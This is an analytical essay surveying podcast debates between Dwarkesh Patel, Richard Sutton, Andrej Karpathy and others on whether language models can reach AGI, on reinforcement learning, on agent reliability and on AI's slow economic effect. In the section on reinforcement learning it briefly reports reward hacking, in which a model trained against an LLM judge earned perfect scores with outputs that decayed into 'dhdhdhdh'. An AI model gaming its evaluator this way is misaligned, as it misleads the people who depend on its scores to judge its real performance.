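Sutton began by arguing to Patel that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, rather than what will happen. Patel replied that a program could hardly imitate trillions of words without a model of the world. Sutton answered that the people who wrote the words have such a model, and the language model only mimics them.

He then argued that a language model has no goal. He defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, a definition he takes from the AI pioneer John McCarthy. Patel suggested that predicting the next token was a goal. Sutton disagreed, saying that the prediction has no effect on the world and that the same text arrives whether or not the model predicts it.

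Sutton said that without a goal there is no right thing to say, and so no **ground truth**, meaning a fact that can show that the model was wrong. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that earns a reward. A system that predicts events can also compare its prediction with what happens next. During a conversation, a chatbot neither earns a reward nor checks a prediction in this way, so he concluded that it cannot learn from experience. He also denied that it has prior knowledge, because a prior is a first guess at the truth and there is no truth to check it against.

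Patel pointed out that you can ask a model what the user will say next. Sutton said that it would answer but would not be surprised if the user said something else, and would not change, by which he meant a lasting change. As Patel said, a model does react within a session, for example by trying another approach to a mathematics problem when the first is failing. Sutton's argument here is therefore about memory, and Patel already agreed with it.

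Patel's better objection was that models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so they seemed to have the goal of getting the answers right. Sutton replied that mathematics is different because its consequences can be calculated, while people have to learn about the physical world by trying things. But he accepted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof. That is a large concession, because companies were training models on code and other checkable tasks in much the same way. His claims about goals and ground truth fit a model that has only been pretrained much better than they fit the products people were using. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a critical commentary, calls this sort of argument essentialism, in which critics declare that LLMs can never do something because they lack some property, then ignore examples of LLMs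 doing it.

Sutton's argument is stronger for agents at work. As *Echo* (2026) explains, an agent in a digital workspace collects plenty of experience but gets no automatic signal of whether an action achieved what the user wanted. An agent of Sutton's design would have the same problem, because it also needs a reward. When Patel asked what the reward would be, Sutton said it was arbitrary, such as winning for a chess player or nuts for a squirrel, and that he would add a reward for understanding the environment better.

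Sutton's design partly solves this problem. It combines a policy that chooses actions, a value function of the kind Sutskever described, a way of recognising the current situation, and a **transition model** that predicts what each action will lead to. The value function lets a founder learn from progress on a startup that may pay off only after ten years. The agent can also check the transition model against what happens next, without any reward. Today's chatbots most clearly lack this part of Sutton's proposal.

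### Do children learn by imitation?

Patel said that children begin by imitating the people around them and only later learn from experience. "No, of course not," said Sutton. He said that infants wave their hands and move their eyes with no example to copy. When Patel mentioned school, Sutton said that formal schooling was an exception and that squirrels learn about the world without it. He thought that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

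Patel's best example came from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting seals in the Arctic takes many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat safely, and no individual could work them all out. Young hunters have to copy their elders, perhaps with small changes. Sutton agreed, but called this imitation a small thing on top of trial and error.

Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "imitation". Sutton meant supervised learning, in which a teacher supplies the exact output. He clarified this in 2026 in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. A teacher can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris, but not which muscles to move to say "Paris". The child has to find those movements by trying. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student, added that if he copied Sutton's mouth movements exactly, a different sound would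 come out. Sutton also said that learning from other people is extremely important, and Patel never claimed that children receive instructions for their muscles.

Sutton is probably right about infants, but this doesn't count for much against language models. An LLM produces text, and its training data is text, so it can get exact examples of its own output in a way that a child learning to speak cannot. Patel made a similar point in his essay, suggesting that supervised learning might be to human culture what planes are to birds. The two men also had different abilities in mind. Patel wanted to explain how people reach the moon, and Sutton wanted to explain what they share with other animals. (Karpathy took up the comparison with animals in his own interview the following month.)

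### Starting from human data

Patel's main objection was that imitation gives a model a starting point. He said people who build LLMs also expect most future computing power to go into learning from experience. Like Douglas, he thought pretraining supplies the first successes for rewards to build on, and he asked why this was the wrong place to begin.

Sutton agreed that, in principle, it didn't have to be bad to start with human knowledge and then add methods that scale. He said researchers could have done this in every case covered by the bitter lesson, but in practice it had always turned out badly. He guessed that people become psychologically committed to the human knowledge and then lose to rivals who aren't.

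Go is the best test, because the human knowledge there came as data. DeepMind's AlphaGo began by learning from human games, and AlphaZero, which learned only from its own play, was better. Sutton credited the improvement to leaving out human knowledge. But he had also told Patel about another difference between the programs: AlphaZero used temporal difference learning, his own technique for learning from changes in expected success during a game, while AlphaGo waited for the final result.

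Patel drew a different conclusion from the same history. AlphaGo started from human data and still became superhuman. He wrote that a method that starts from nothing may well win in the end, but that the first AGI could still begin with imitation. The latter point matters more for timelines. Sutton wrote in his essay that human knowledge helps in the short term, so the pattern he described implies that another method will overtake language models, but not that they will fall short of AGI before then.

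Patel also argued that imitation and reinforcement learning are not separate categories. He described pretraining as reinforcement learning with one-token episodes, in which the model guesses the next token and gets a reward based on how well it predicted the real one.

The comparison holds, except that pretraining makes larger updates on average. Suppose the next word is "Paris" and the model gives it a 1% chance. If the model learned by trial and error, with a reward of 1 for the right word and 0 for any other, it would guess "Paris" about once in a hundred tries and learn only from that try. Pretraining shows it the right word every time. Both methods change the parameters in the same direction, but the average change is a hundred times as large in pretraining.

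This explains why pretraining is an efficient way to begin, but it doesn't answer Sutton's objection. An episode that ends after one token has no consequences, and the right answer is still whatever a person wrote. Patel accepted that, but he thought it mattered more whether imitation helps a model learn from ground truth afterwards. He said it obviously does, since nobody could have trained a model to win Olympiad gold by reward alone. This is good evidence that imitation helps in mathematics and code, where a computer can check the result.

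He then borrowed a comparison from Sutskever, who had likened pretraining data to fossil fuels. Patel wrote that fossil fuels will run out, but using them did not put civilisation on a dead-end track, because nobody could have gone straight from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels without a cheap and plentiful fuel. The comparison shows that a limited resource can be useful, but not what it leads to. Coal powered the industry that eventually made solar panels, but solar panels are not improved coal engines. Language models might likewise help researchers invent a successor without becoming one. Patel allowed for this, writing that if LLMs reached AGI first, the systems they went on to build would almost certainly follow Sutton's vision.

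Sutton told Patel that a digital agent could learn about the world once and then be the starting point for its copies. He thought this would be much more important than learning from people. But he was more cautious than Patel about merging what many copies had learned. He said an agent that read in another's knowledge might also take in viruses or hidden goals, and could lose its mind this way.

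### What models lack, and what they could become

Few dispute that present models lack continual learning. Patel listed this among the "genuine basic gaps" that Sutton had identified. He added that if a model produces tens of thousands of tokens and the only feedback is whether it succeeded, that feedback carries at most one bit of information.

As a partial exception, Javed mentioned that the company behind the programming tool Cursor updates some of its models with data from their users. But it pools data from many users for each update, because training a network on one example at a time damages what it has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. An individual user therefore can't teach the model anything specific. Other developers keep lessons in files. *Forage V2* (2026) stores them as documents that a different model can read, which makes them easy to inspect but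 leaves the parameters unchanged.

The evidence that language models could never be the base for continual learning is much weaker. Sutton's technical reasons were that networks forget, lose their ability to learn after long training, and generalise badly. He told Patel that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, finds solutions to the training problems but does nothing to favour ones that also work on new problems. He said that when models do generalise, it is because researchers kept adjusting them until they did. But these are faults of deep learning in general, and a network trained only on rewards would have them too. His statement that "we're not seeing transfer anywhere" is also too strong, since other researchers improved models' algebra by training them on algorithm puzzles.

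Sutton told Sequoia that forgetting is "totally curable". One part of his cure gives every weight, or parameter, its own step size, which controls how far a single example can move it. Most weights would have tiny step sizes, so new lessons would barely change them. The other part, an algorithm called continual backprop, keeps adding units with random weights, because a network gradually loses the random variety it started with.

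When asked whether these methods could work for LLMs, Javed said "absolutely". Developers could not apply them to an existing model, because the algorithms learn how to learn while they acquire knowledge. Developers would have to train a new foundation model from scratch, but Javed had no objection to pretraining it as much as they liked. This position is much milder than "dead end". Companies would have to discard their trained parameters, but they could keep their text and chips, and they train new models regularly anyway. Patel had hoped for an even cheaper route, in which a model calls a tool to train itself on material it chooses and is rewarded through reinforcement learning when this helps. Patel said he was agnostic about whether this would work, and researchers had told him that just training a model on everything it observes does not work well.

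Sutton has since weakened the broader claim. In a talk in June 2026, he argued that discovery requires producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the good ones, and that purely generative AI cannot evaluate them. But The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* (2026) points out that in the same talk he named AlphaEvolve and Claude Code as systems whose work is both novel and good. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, language models propose programs and automatic tests score them. Both systems are built on language models, so they show that an LLM can be part of a system that discovers things when something else supplies the evaluation.

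### Oak Lab and the missing three quarters

In July 2026 Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, an AI company founded by the game developer John Carmack, to start Oak Lab. In his announcement, Sutton called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient", according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*. Oak Lab is based on what Sutton and Javed call the big world hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the world is far more complex than any agent, partly because it contains other agents, so no amount of advance training can prepare a system for the particular part of the world it will meet.

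Its plan is an architecture called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". The agent notices a feature of its surroundings, sets itself the problem of bringing that feature about, learns a way to do it (an option), and adds what it has learned to its transition model. In the MIT lecture, Sutton illustrated this with a video of a baby trying to get a toy to make its sound again. He admitted that OaK needs reliable continual learning, which researchers had needed for 40 years, and that its absence was the main reason he had no large-scale examples to show.

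Oak Lab's first published results are also small. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* reports that the lab's new algorithm learned real patterns in noisy data, while the standard method also learned the noise. This is useful for an agent that learns from raw experience, but it is little evidence of whether such an agent could match an LLM.

The company's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Javed said this is impossible with current technology but could be feasible in five to ten years. Sutton reasoned that if efficiency doubles every 18 months, ten years brings a hundredfold gain, so the equivalent today would be 2,000 watts. Five years would bring only a tenfold gain. Alfred Lin of Sequoia replied that research labs already have far more power than that. Javed said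 he saw no research group that believed it was possible, and that the big companies could not risk a new method that made their products worse before it made them better. Sutton had talked to Sequoia that day about investing, so he had a reason to make the alternative sound close.

In the same interview he called language models an amazing scientific breakthrough, and objected only that people treat them as all of AI. He said skilled use of language is "like 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He gave no method for the estimate, so it doesn't imply a date for AGI. In 2025 he gave language less weight, telling Patel it was a small veneer on the surface. He listed learning a model of the world and then planning with it among the abilities still missing, and said AI had never done this. Javed narrowed the claim to models built on concepts that the system discovers for itself. The narrower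 claim is needed because DeepMind's MuZero had already learned models of board games and Atari games and planned with them.

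## Andrej Karpathy on why useful agents will take a decade (October 2025)

Andrej Karpathy also thought language models lacked important abilities, but unlike Sutton, he expected developers to build on these models. He had co-founded OpenAI, led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, and was preparing a course on AI when he came on the show. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel asked him why he spoke of the decade of agents when others in the industry had called 2025 the year of agents.

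Karpathy described an agent as something like "an employee or an intern that you would hire". He said nobody would hire Claude or Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) that way because they weren't intelligent enough, handled images and other media poorly, couldn't operate a computer and didn't remember what you told them. He expected fixing all of this to take about a decade.

The day before, the programmer Simon Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, a blog post named after the episode, Willison (2025) explained that he uses "agent" to mean a model that runs tools in a loop, and that good coding agents of this kind already existed. He agreed that agents able to replace an employee were not arriving in 2025.

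The episode's title mentions AGI, but Karpathy's answer was about agents. He defines AGI as a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person, including physical work, so a digital intern would not qualify. He seems to have accepted the title, though, because he later wrote on X that ten years "should otherwise be a very bullish timeline for AGI" (reported in Roytburg, 2025, *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?*).

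### Where the decade comes from

Patel said he could list the missing abilities but couldn't tell whether continual learning would take five years or fifty. Karpathy answered that he had spent about 15 years watching people's predictions about AI and how they turned out. He thought the problems were solvable but difficult, and "if I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me". The estimate is therefore an experienced person's guess, and he offered no record of his own past forecasts to check it against.

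He did say that, in his experience, researchers kept trying to build the complete agent too early. From about 2013 many of them trained agents on Atari games, and he thought OpenAI made the same mistake. His own project there tried to train an agent to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He said this was far too early, because an agent that hits keys at random almost never earns a first reward. His first-hand account supports Douglas and Patel's case for starting from a pretrained model.

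Karpathy also expected the next ten years to look much like the last ten. He had rebuilt a 1989 neural network that recognised handwritten digits. Using algorithms from the following 33 years halved its error rate, but reducing it further took ten times more data and much longer training. He concluded that data, chips, software and algorithms have to improve together.

Karpathy thought language models needed "three or four or five more" major changes in training methods. He said an earlier change, teaching models to converse by imitating people, took two to three years. At that pace, the remaining changes would take 6 to 15 years. Karpathy didn't do this calculation himself, but his estimate of a decade is near the middle of that range.

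In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi Mowshowitz called it "rather crazy" to expect the pace of progress from 2025 to 2035 to resemble that of 2015 to 2025, since investment was now huge and AI was already speeding up AI research. The scale of investment was not in dispute, but whether AI was already speeding up research still was.

### Why he called reinforcement learning terrible

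Karpathy told Patel that "reinforcement learning is terrible", and that everything before it was much worse. He objected to how reinforcement learning assigns credit. If a model makes 100 attempts at a mathematics problem and three reach the right answer, training makes every step of those three more likely, including wrong turns the model took before it recovered. He described this as "sucking supervision through a straw", because a long attempt yields a single number, which training applies to every step.

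This noise matters less when developers can run more attempts. Suppose a detour lowers the chance of a right answer from 5% to 3%. In 100 attempts with the detour and 100 without it, we'd expect three successes and five. But luck would hide or reverse that difference in about three batches out of ten, and the model would then learn nothing useful about the detour or learn the wrong thing. With 5,000 attempts of each kind, we'd expect 150 successes and 250, a difference that luck would almost never reverse. So the noise makes reinforcement learning need more computation, especially for long tasks, but doesn't stop it from working. Karpathy said that reinforcement learning could find solutions no person would have thought of.

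In Karpathy's view, people review a solution and decide which parts went well. Patel asked why developers didn't score each step in the same way. Karpathy said that a computer can easily compare a final answer with the correct one, but that nobody has a good automatic way to give credit for half a solution. Companies use language models as judges, and a model trained against such a judge learns to exploit its errors. In one case he recalled, the scores suddenly became perfect because the judge gave 100% to solutions that began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". Developers can train the judge to reject this string, but there will always be others that fool it.

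Karpathy thought training against a model judge might work for 10 or 20 steps but not for 1,000. But Yin and colleagues got good results on chat by training against a learned judge, so the limit may be higher than he suggested, at least for short replies.

Another problem with training a model on its own reflections about its experience is that they vary too little. Karpathy said that ChatGPT has about three jokes, and that if you ask a model ten times for its thoughts on a book chapter, you get nearly the same thoughts each time. Each answer looks fine, but a model that trains on too many of them gets worse.

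Karpathy thought that people spend the day filling something like a context window and that sleep then moves part of it into lasting memory. Language models have no such stage. He suggested that a model might learn from its work by going through the day's events, generating practice material from them and storing the result in a small add-on for each user. That is close to the design Patel considered in 2026, but it requires the kind of self-generated training data that Karpathy said goes wrong.

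### Coding agents and the cognitive core

Days before the interview, Karpathy released nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that cover every stage of building a small ChatGPT. He wrote it in a little over a month and found that coding agents did not help overall. Instead, he mostly typed the start of a line and let a model complete it.

In one example, Karpathy was training a model on eight chips, which have to share their results at every step. He had written his own short routine for this, but the agents kept trying to replace it with the standard component. They also added error handling he didn't want and used outdated functions.

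Agents did help Karpathy in two places. One was an automatic report, which was routine code, and the other was a part he rewrote in Rust, a programming language he was still learning. For the Rust part, he had a working Python version to copy and tests to run against the new one.

Patel pointed out that scenarios like *AI 2027* start with AI automating AI research, and that agents seemed to be worst at that sort of code. Karpathy agreed that this was why his timelines were "a bit longer". He said models were not good at writing code that nobody had written before, which is what AI researchers need. Mowshowitz accepted this as evidence for longer timelines, though he thought Karpathy's standards and problems were both unusually demanding.

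Karpathy attributed some of this to the models' memory. Pretraining gives a model both knowledge and general methods for thinking, such as picking up a pattern from examples in the prompt. He suspected that the knowledge holds models back, because they rely on it when they should be working something out. People are bad at memorising, which forces them to look for patterns. He wanted developers to strip out most of the knowledge and keep a **cognitive core**, a model with perhaps a billion parameters that thinks well and looks up facts when it needs them. He imagined having a productive conversation with such a model in 20 years.

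Patel thought this estimate was too cautious. He expected the core to end up far smaller than a billion parameters, because an open OpenAI model with 20 billion was already better than the original GPT-4, which had over a trillion. Karpathy replied that a model needs some basic knowledge to think with. He added that most internet text is junk and that today's models are large partly because they have to memorise it, so cleaner data would allow smaller models.

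Mowshowitz predicted that the whole idea is wrong, because knowledge is part of thinking. A reader of his blog offered a narrower defence of it. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever produces the right answer, so a model that remembers an answer gets rewarded for recalling it and never has to learn the reasoning. That seems plausible, and developers could test it by training on problems whose answers are missing from the pretraining text. But the argument only supports keeping answers out of the training data, and a model can know a great deal without them.

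### The march of nines

Karpathy based much of his caution on the history of self-driving cars. In 1986 Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated a truck that drove itself. In about 2014 a friend at Waymo, Google's self-driving project, gave him a perfect ride around Palo Alto, and he thought the product was close. In October 2025 he still considered self-driving unfinished because few cars were in service and staff in control centres helped them.

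Karpathy attributed the long timeline to what he called a "march of nines." A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, and he said each additional nine, first 99% and then 99.9%, takes the same amount of work. In his five years at Tesla, he said, the team got through two or three nines.

For an agent, the nines matter because errors accumulate over a long task, as in Douglas's example of a 100-step job. The table extends his example to other task lengths and levels of reliability, assuming that errors are independent and that every step must succeed:

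| Chance of getting each step right | 10-step task | 100-step task | 1,000-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Almost none |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each extra nine of reliability lets an agent take on a task ten times as long with the same chance of success. If every nine takes the same effort, steady work produces exponential growth in task length. METR's time horizons also grow exponentially. At the seven-month doubling time that Patel quoted in April 2025, they grow tenfold in about 23 months. Two or three nines in five years at Tesla works out to one every 20 to 30 months. Karpathy's argument for caution therefore implies much the same growth that people with short timelines were extrapolating.

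They disagree about how many nines a useful agent needs. METR's usual horizon requires a model to succeed only half the time, which few employers would accept. Raising the success rate on the same task from 50% to 99% means cutting errors per step by a factor of about 70, or nearly two nines. At 23 months per nine, that takes about three and a half years. A decade at Tesla's pace would bring four to six nines.

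The figures in the table hold only if one mistake ruins the task, which is often untrue of software. A programmer can undo a bad change, and an agent can run the tests and try again. If the agent gets 99% of steps right but catches and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, it finishes the 100-step task about 90% of the time instead of 37%. Checking adds a nine to its reliability per step, from 99% to 99.9%, though it makes as many mistakes as before. This works only for mistakes that the checks can find, and an agent that misunderstood the task may write tests based on the same misunderstanding.

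Karpathy didn't think software was forgiving anyway. A mistake in production code can leak millions of people's personal data, and he called the possible damage "almost unbounded". Patel added that human drivers make a serious mistake about once every seven years, and that a coding agent would do the equivalent amount of work much sooner because it writes code constantly. This is a good reason for care with code that runs a bank, but it doesn't apply to a script for one person's use, and Karpathy made an exception for casual projects.

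Patel raised two other differences between self-driving cars and agents. Much of the work on self-driving went into teaching cars to recognise what they saw, whereas language models already have a good deal of common sense. He suggested that moving an agent to a new job might therefore be like moving a working car to a new city. Karpathy wasn't sure how much the models could already do without further work, since they still had many gaps. Patel also said that another copy of a model costs far less than another car. Karpathy fully agreed, calling bits "a million times easier" than anything physical.

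Karpathy didn't expect firms to wait until AI was almost perfectly reliable before using it. He thought AI might do 80% of the work in call centres and pass the rest to people who each supervised five AIs. So he could expect a lot of economic use well before anyone hired an agent as an intern, although he thought the effect would blend into the usual 2% annual economic growth.

### Ghosts instead of animals

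Two weeks before the interview, Karpathy (2025) had responded to Sutton's appearance on the show in *Animals vs Ghosts*, and he repeated the argument to Patel. Sutton wanted a system that learns from experience as an animal does, but Karpathy said that animals don't start from nothing. A zebra runs after its mother within minutes of being born, an ability that must come from evolution rather than from trial and error in its own lifetime.

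Developers can't rerun evolution, so they train models to imitate what people have put on the internet. Karpathy called this pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical way to get a model to the point where reinforcement learning can work. He said that because this process is so different from evolution, it produces something more like a ghost or spirit than an animal, fully digital and mimicking people. He thought developers should make these ghosts more animal-like over time.

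Patel repeated Erdil's point about the size of the genome and objected that evolution must mainly have supplied a way of learning, whereas pretraining supplies knowledge. Karpathy accepted much of this, but replied that pretraining also teaches models how to learn within a session.

His answer weakens Sutton's argument from squirrels, because much of what a squirrel can do is also innate. It doesn't address the complaint that models stop learning after release, which Karpathy shared. He claimed more than the evidence supports when he said that people hardly use reinforcement learning except for physical skills such as throwing a ball. Mowshowitz disagreed, saying he predicts people's behaviour, including his own, better when he assumes they use it more widely.

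### Reaction and clarification

According to Roytburg, one chief executive wrote on X that if the interview didn't pop the AI bubble, nothing would. The podcaster John Coogan noted that Sutton had appeared only weeks before and said the tech community was "experiencing whiplash".

Karpathy then posted a clarification, calling his timelines 5 to 10 times more pessimistic than those heard at an AI house party in San Francisco, but still optimistic compared with a rising number of people who deny that AI matters. Mowshowitz pointed out that this implies the partygoers expect AGI in one or two years. Mowshowitz's own circle expected it in 4 to 10 years, so Karpathy was at the late end of a normal range. The AI safety researcher Rob Miles found it strange that "AGI is one decade away" now counted as the anti-hype position, since a decade might not be enough time to prepare.

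Miessler (2025), in *Why I Think Karpathy is Wrong on the AGI Timeline*, preferred a different definition of AGI and said that the systems people build around models matter more than the models.

### Coding agents since December 2025

Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents within about two months. In November 2025 he was writing 80% of his code by hand and leaving 20% to agents, and by December the shares had reversed, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. He called it the biggest change to his work in about two decades of programming. He still advised people to watch agents "like a hawk" on code that matters. Their mistakes were now the subtle ones a hasty junior developer makes, such as building on a wrong assumption without checking it, or writing 1,000 lines where 100 would do.

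In a February 2026 post that Willison quotes, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn’t work before December and basically work since". His example was a dashboard for his home cameras, for which an agent set up the server, installed a model, built the web page and wrote a report in 30 minutes. He said the work would have taken him a weekend three months earlier. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* adds that he still thought agents needed human direction, judgement and taste.

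By March Karpathy was also using agents on nanochat again. He had built autoresearch, in which an agent runs hundreds of experiments to find better ways to train it. That month he wrote that "this is what post-agi feels like" and that he hadn't touched anything, according to NewsX's *Who is Andrej Karpathy?*. Willison says that Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, used a version of the method on a 20-year-old piece of the company's software, and that about 120 automated experiments made it 53% faster on benchmarks. Willison thought this would have been impossible without the software's 974 existing tests.

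That weakens one of Karpathy's reasons for a long timeline, since his evidence that agents couldn't help with new AI code was nanochat. But autoresearch gives an agent a number to improve and lets it try any number of times, which isn't the same as writing an unusual codebase from a description. Karpathy had made that distinction in November 2025, when he wrote that AI does well at a task when it can start over, make many attempts efficiently and have each one scored automatically. In April 2026 he gave this as one reason why AI had advanced so much faster at coding than at writing. The other was that companies pay more for coding, so developers assign more people to it.

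None of this addresses Karpathy's comparison of a useful agent to an intern. An agent that restructures a codebase in an hour may still forget its user's preferences the next day, and continual learning was on his original list of what agents lacked. He didn't give a new timeline in any of these posts. In October 2026, according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*, he wrote that the most advanced systems could do in weeks work that had taken leading experts years, while most professionals still saw only a modest benefit. People were also struggling to check the output, and he expected mathematicians to spend a while on 722 new AI-written manuscripts.

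## Whether slow adoption or weak models explains AI's small economic effect

Karpathy said most professionals were getting a modest benefit from AI. This puzzled Patel too, and he raised it with many of his guests. Models passed hard exams and wrote working programs, yet few firms had replaced staff with them. Some guests blamed slow **economic diffusion**, the spread of a technology through firms and jobs after it becomes available. Others thought the models couldn't yet do whole jobs, so firms had little worth adopting.

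If AI's economic effect is small because firms are slow to adopt it, that is no reason to doubt that AGI is close. If the models are weak, the small effect is evidence that they lack abilities that jobs require, which favours later dates for AGI. Slow adoption could also delay AGI's own economic effects for years, whereas they would come quickly if weak models were the only obstacle.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

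Erdil blamed the models. Patel asked him how much he would change his mind if AI could book a flight by the end of 2026. Erdil expected AI to do this by the end of 2025 but thought it would matter little, because almost nobody is paid just to book flights. He said booking flights and hotels takes up a small part of travel agents' time, though people imagine it is their whole job. He thought people with short timelines made the same mistake about most jobs.

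Patel replied that everything else people do on a computer is made up of tasks like booking a flight. Erdil compared this to saying that everything people do consists of moving parts of their bodies. Each movement is simple, but combining them is hard.

If booking took up a fifth of a travel agent's week (an invented figure), software that did it perfectly would let four agents do the work of five, but the agency would still need those four.

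Amodei expected AGI much sooner than Erdil but drew a similar distinction. In Patel's interview of 13 February 2026, he recalled predicting that AI would soon write 90% of the lines of code, which he said had since happened at Anthropic and some of its customers. People wrongly took him to mean that firms would need 90% fewer engineers. He placed several stages between those two outcomes, one of which is AI doing 90% of an engineer's tasks from start to finish, including testing features and writing memos. He thought AI was moving through these stages very quickly, so he and Erdil disagreed mainly about how long AI would take to do the rest of the job.

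Bricken and Douglas thought the obstacle was a lack of training data. Bricken told Patel that even if AI progress stopped, companies could automate white-collar work within five years, if necessary by teaching models every task by hand. Douglas agreed that current algorithms were good enough, given the right data, and that collecting it would cost very little compared with white-collar salaries. He imagined pretraining a model on recordings of "every screen in America".

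This reasoning works best for tasks that many people do in the same way. Suppose it costs $1 million to teach a model a task, and the task takes 5% of the time of workers who earn $80,000 a year. If 10,000 people do the task, automating it saves $40 million a year. If one person does it, automating it saves $4,000 a year, and the training takes 250 years to pay for itself. Patel's biologist, who judged slides prepared by her own laboratory's method, is closer to the second case.

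In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that the biggest American companies weren't rebuilding their work around AI because the models couldn't learn on the job, not because managers were stodgy. He thought that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped. Greenblatt disagreed with him about learning but also doubted that AI would automate white-collar work on a massive scale without further progress. Neither forecast can be tested, because progress continued.

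### Would firms hire AGI as easily as a person?

In December 2025 Patel called the slow-diffusion explanation "cope", meaning a comforting excuse. He borrowed the writer Steven Byrnes's argument that skilled immigrants fit into a new economy without anyone redesigning it for them, and that AGI could do the same. Patel thought AGI would be even easier to take on than a person, since it could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes. Employers also struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones, and a bad hire is expensive, but a firm could make more copies of a model that already worked well.

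He concluded that if models were as capable as knowledge workers, who together earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, firms would spend trillions on them. He said AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude short of that. Three orders of magnitude would have been closer, because OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning about $30 billion a year, a thousandth of $30 trillion.

Byrnes's comparison is a good reason to think that AGI would spread quickly. It is less useful for explaining the delay so far, since nobody claims that the models of 2025 were like skilled immigrants. It also makes hiring people sound easier than it is. Foreign doctors often have to requalify, and Patel himself told Amodei that new employees may not be very useful for their first few months. Firms also have long-established procedures for hiring people but few for adopting AI.

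Patel put the argument to Amodei, who answered with the example of Claude Code. Any developer can set it up easily, but individuals and young startups adopt it many months before large companies do. At a large company, lawyers and security staff have to approve it, and executives have to justify spending perhaps $50 million and plan how to introduce it to 3,000 developers. Amodei summed this up as "fast adoption, but not infinitely fast". He didn't think existing models were AGI held back by slow customers, and said everyone in Washington would know if AGI existed. Patel accepted that diffusion might cause a slight slowdown.

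Amodei's example is good evidence because the model and the work are the same, so the delay must come from the firm. But a delay of months could not explain why AI had changed most offices so little in the three years since ChatGPT. Other professions may be slower than programmers, who are used to new software. Amodei also attributed part of the delay to the models, which he said had to become more reliable at using a computer, although their score on OSWorld, a test of that skill, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in 15 months.

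Patel then asked why Anthropic wasn't buying more computing power if AGI was so close. Amodei said he was surer about the technology than about the revenue, which might take one or two years after AGI arrived to reach trillions, or at the very most five. Anthropic has to reserve data centres a year or two ahead. If its annualized revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would go from $10 billion at the start of 2026 to $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Fivefold growth would bring only $250 billion, and a company that had committed to spending $1 trillion a year on computing power would go bankrupt. A company can therefore sincerely believe in short timelines and still spend cautiously.

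### Why programmers came first

Patel told Karpathy that businesses paying to build on AI models used them overwhelmingly for coding. He would have expected a general intelligence to take over small tasks from consultants, accountants, and other workers too. Slow adoption doesn't easily explain this pattern, because a bank that is slow to approve AI for its accountants should also be slow to approve it for its programmers.

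Karpathy told Patel that coding suits language models because it consists of text and already has the necessary tools. A code editor can show exactly which lines an agent changed, but nobody had built an equivalent for slides. Patel doubted that this was a full explanation, since models had also disappointed him on tasks that involved only text. His friend Andy Matuschak had tried many ways to get models to write good flashcards, including retraining one, and none satisfied him. Karpathy suggested that prose is less structured than code, but admitted that he didn't have a very good answer.

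These failures are useful evidence because both men wanted to adopt AI, didn't have to persuade a legal department, and still found that it wasn't good enough. But one reader of Patel's December essay pointed out that Claude Code had taken serious engineering to build. Anyone who had tried coding only through a chat window might have decided that models were of little use to programmers, and other professions may still lack an equivalent product. If so, AI could become useful to them sooner than Patel thought, because companies can build such products around existing models.

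### Karpathy on 2% growth

Karpathy expected AI to help keep economic growth at about 2% a year, as the internet had, rather than raise it. He had looked for the effects of AI, computers and mobile phones in the GDP figures and couldn't find them. He said such technologies improve and spread so gradually that their effects average out, and noted that even the iPhone launched without an App Store.

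Patel objected that AGI would be different because it is labour itself. He imagined billions of extra minds starting companies and inventing things, and noted that Hong Kong and Shenzhen had grown by more than 10% a year for decades when they had plenty of capable workers and little capital. Karpathy answered that computers had also replaced labour. He thought Patel was assuming that a complete AGI, a "God in a box", would appear suddenly, whereas he expected real systems to do some things and fail at others. Patel said the Industrial Revolution had raised growth from 0.2% to 2% without any single crucial invention. Karpathy was suspicious of records from before then, but said he was willing to be convinced either way.

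By a rough calculation, 2% may be too low an estimate of annual growth even if AI arrives gradually. Karpathy guessed that knowledge work makes up 10% to 20% of the economy. If AI took over all of it within ten years and the displaced workers became equally productive elsewhere, output would end up 11% to 25% higher. That would add between one and just over two percentage points to annual growth. Growth would stay at 2% only if AI spread more slowly than this or other sources of growth weakened. The result is still far below the 20% that Patel had in mind, which would require AI to add to the workforce, as Erdil and Besiroglu also expected.

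### Revenue

When Patel remarked in April 2025 that call centre workers hadn't been fired yet, Kokotajlo replied that most people following AI had underestimated its deployment as well as its progress. He gave the example of Robin Hanson, who, according to Metaculus' *Will Robin Hanson win a bet that the GPT line of language* (2020), bet that the GPT models would earn less than $1 billion from customers before 2025, and lost.

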